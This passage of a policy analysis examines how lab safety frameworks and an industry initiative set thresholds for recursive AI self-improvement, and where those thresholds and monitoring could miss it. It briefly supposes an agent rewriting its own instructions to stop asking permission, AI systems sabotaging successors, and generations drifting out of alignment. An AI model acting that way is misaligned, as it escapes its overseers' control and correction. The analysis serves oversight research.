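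These thresholds should catch an outer loop once it becomes very fast or can run without human researchers. They could miss a slower loop in which each generation is slightly less aligned than the one before. Anthropic's policy partly fills this gap with a separate category for AI systems that could sabotage their successors. The thresholds would catch inner self-modification only if it produced a large enough gain in research ability or speed. An agent that rewrote its own instructions and stopped asking for permission, but became no more capable, wouldn't reach any of them.

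Reaching a threshold also has weaker consequences than it once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following unilaterally. Its own plans include keeping logs of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for problems. Those logs could reveal self-modification that the threshold misses, if they also cover agents' edits to themselves.

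*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan in which developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each threshold. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model, which matters for both outer and inner self-improvement. But the proposal does not specify where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass the check.

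To help fill such gaps, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* plans to work with developers, evaluators and governments on risk thresholds, ways to monitor systems that can modify their own behaviour, and procedures for raising the alarm. Its definition of RSI begins with a system that improves its own architecture, training process or code. As evidence that this is emerging, it cites companies automating parts of their development pipelines. Rules based on that definition would need to name both the inner and outer forms explicitly. A rule that covered only systems that change themselves could miss a company whose models train their successors, and one that covered only training runs could miss an agent that edits its own code.
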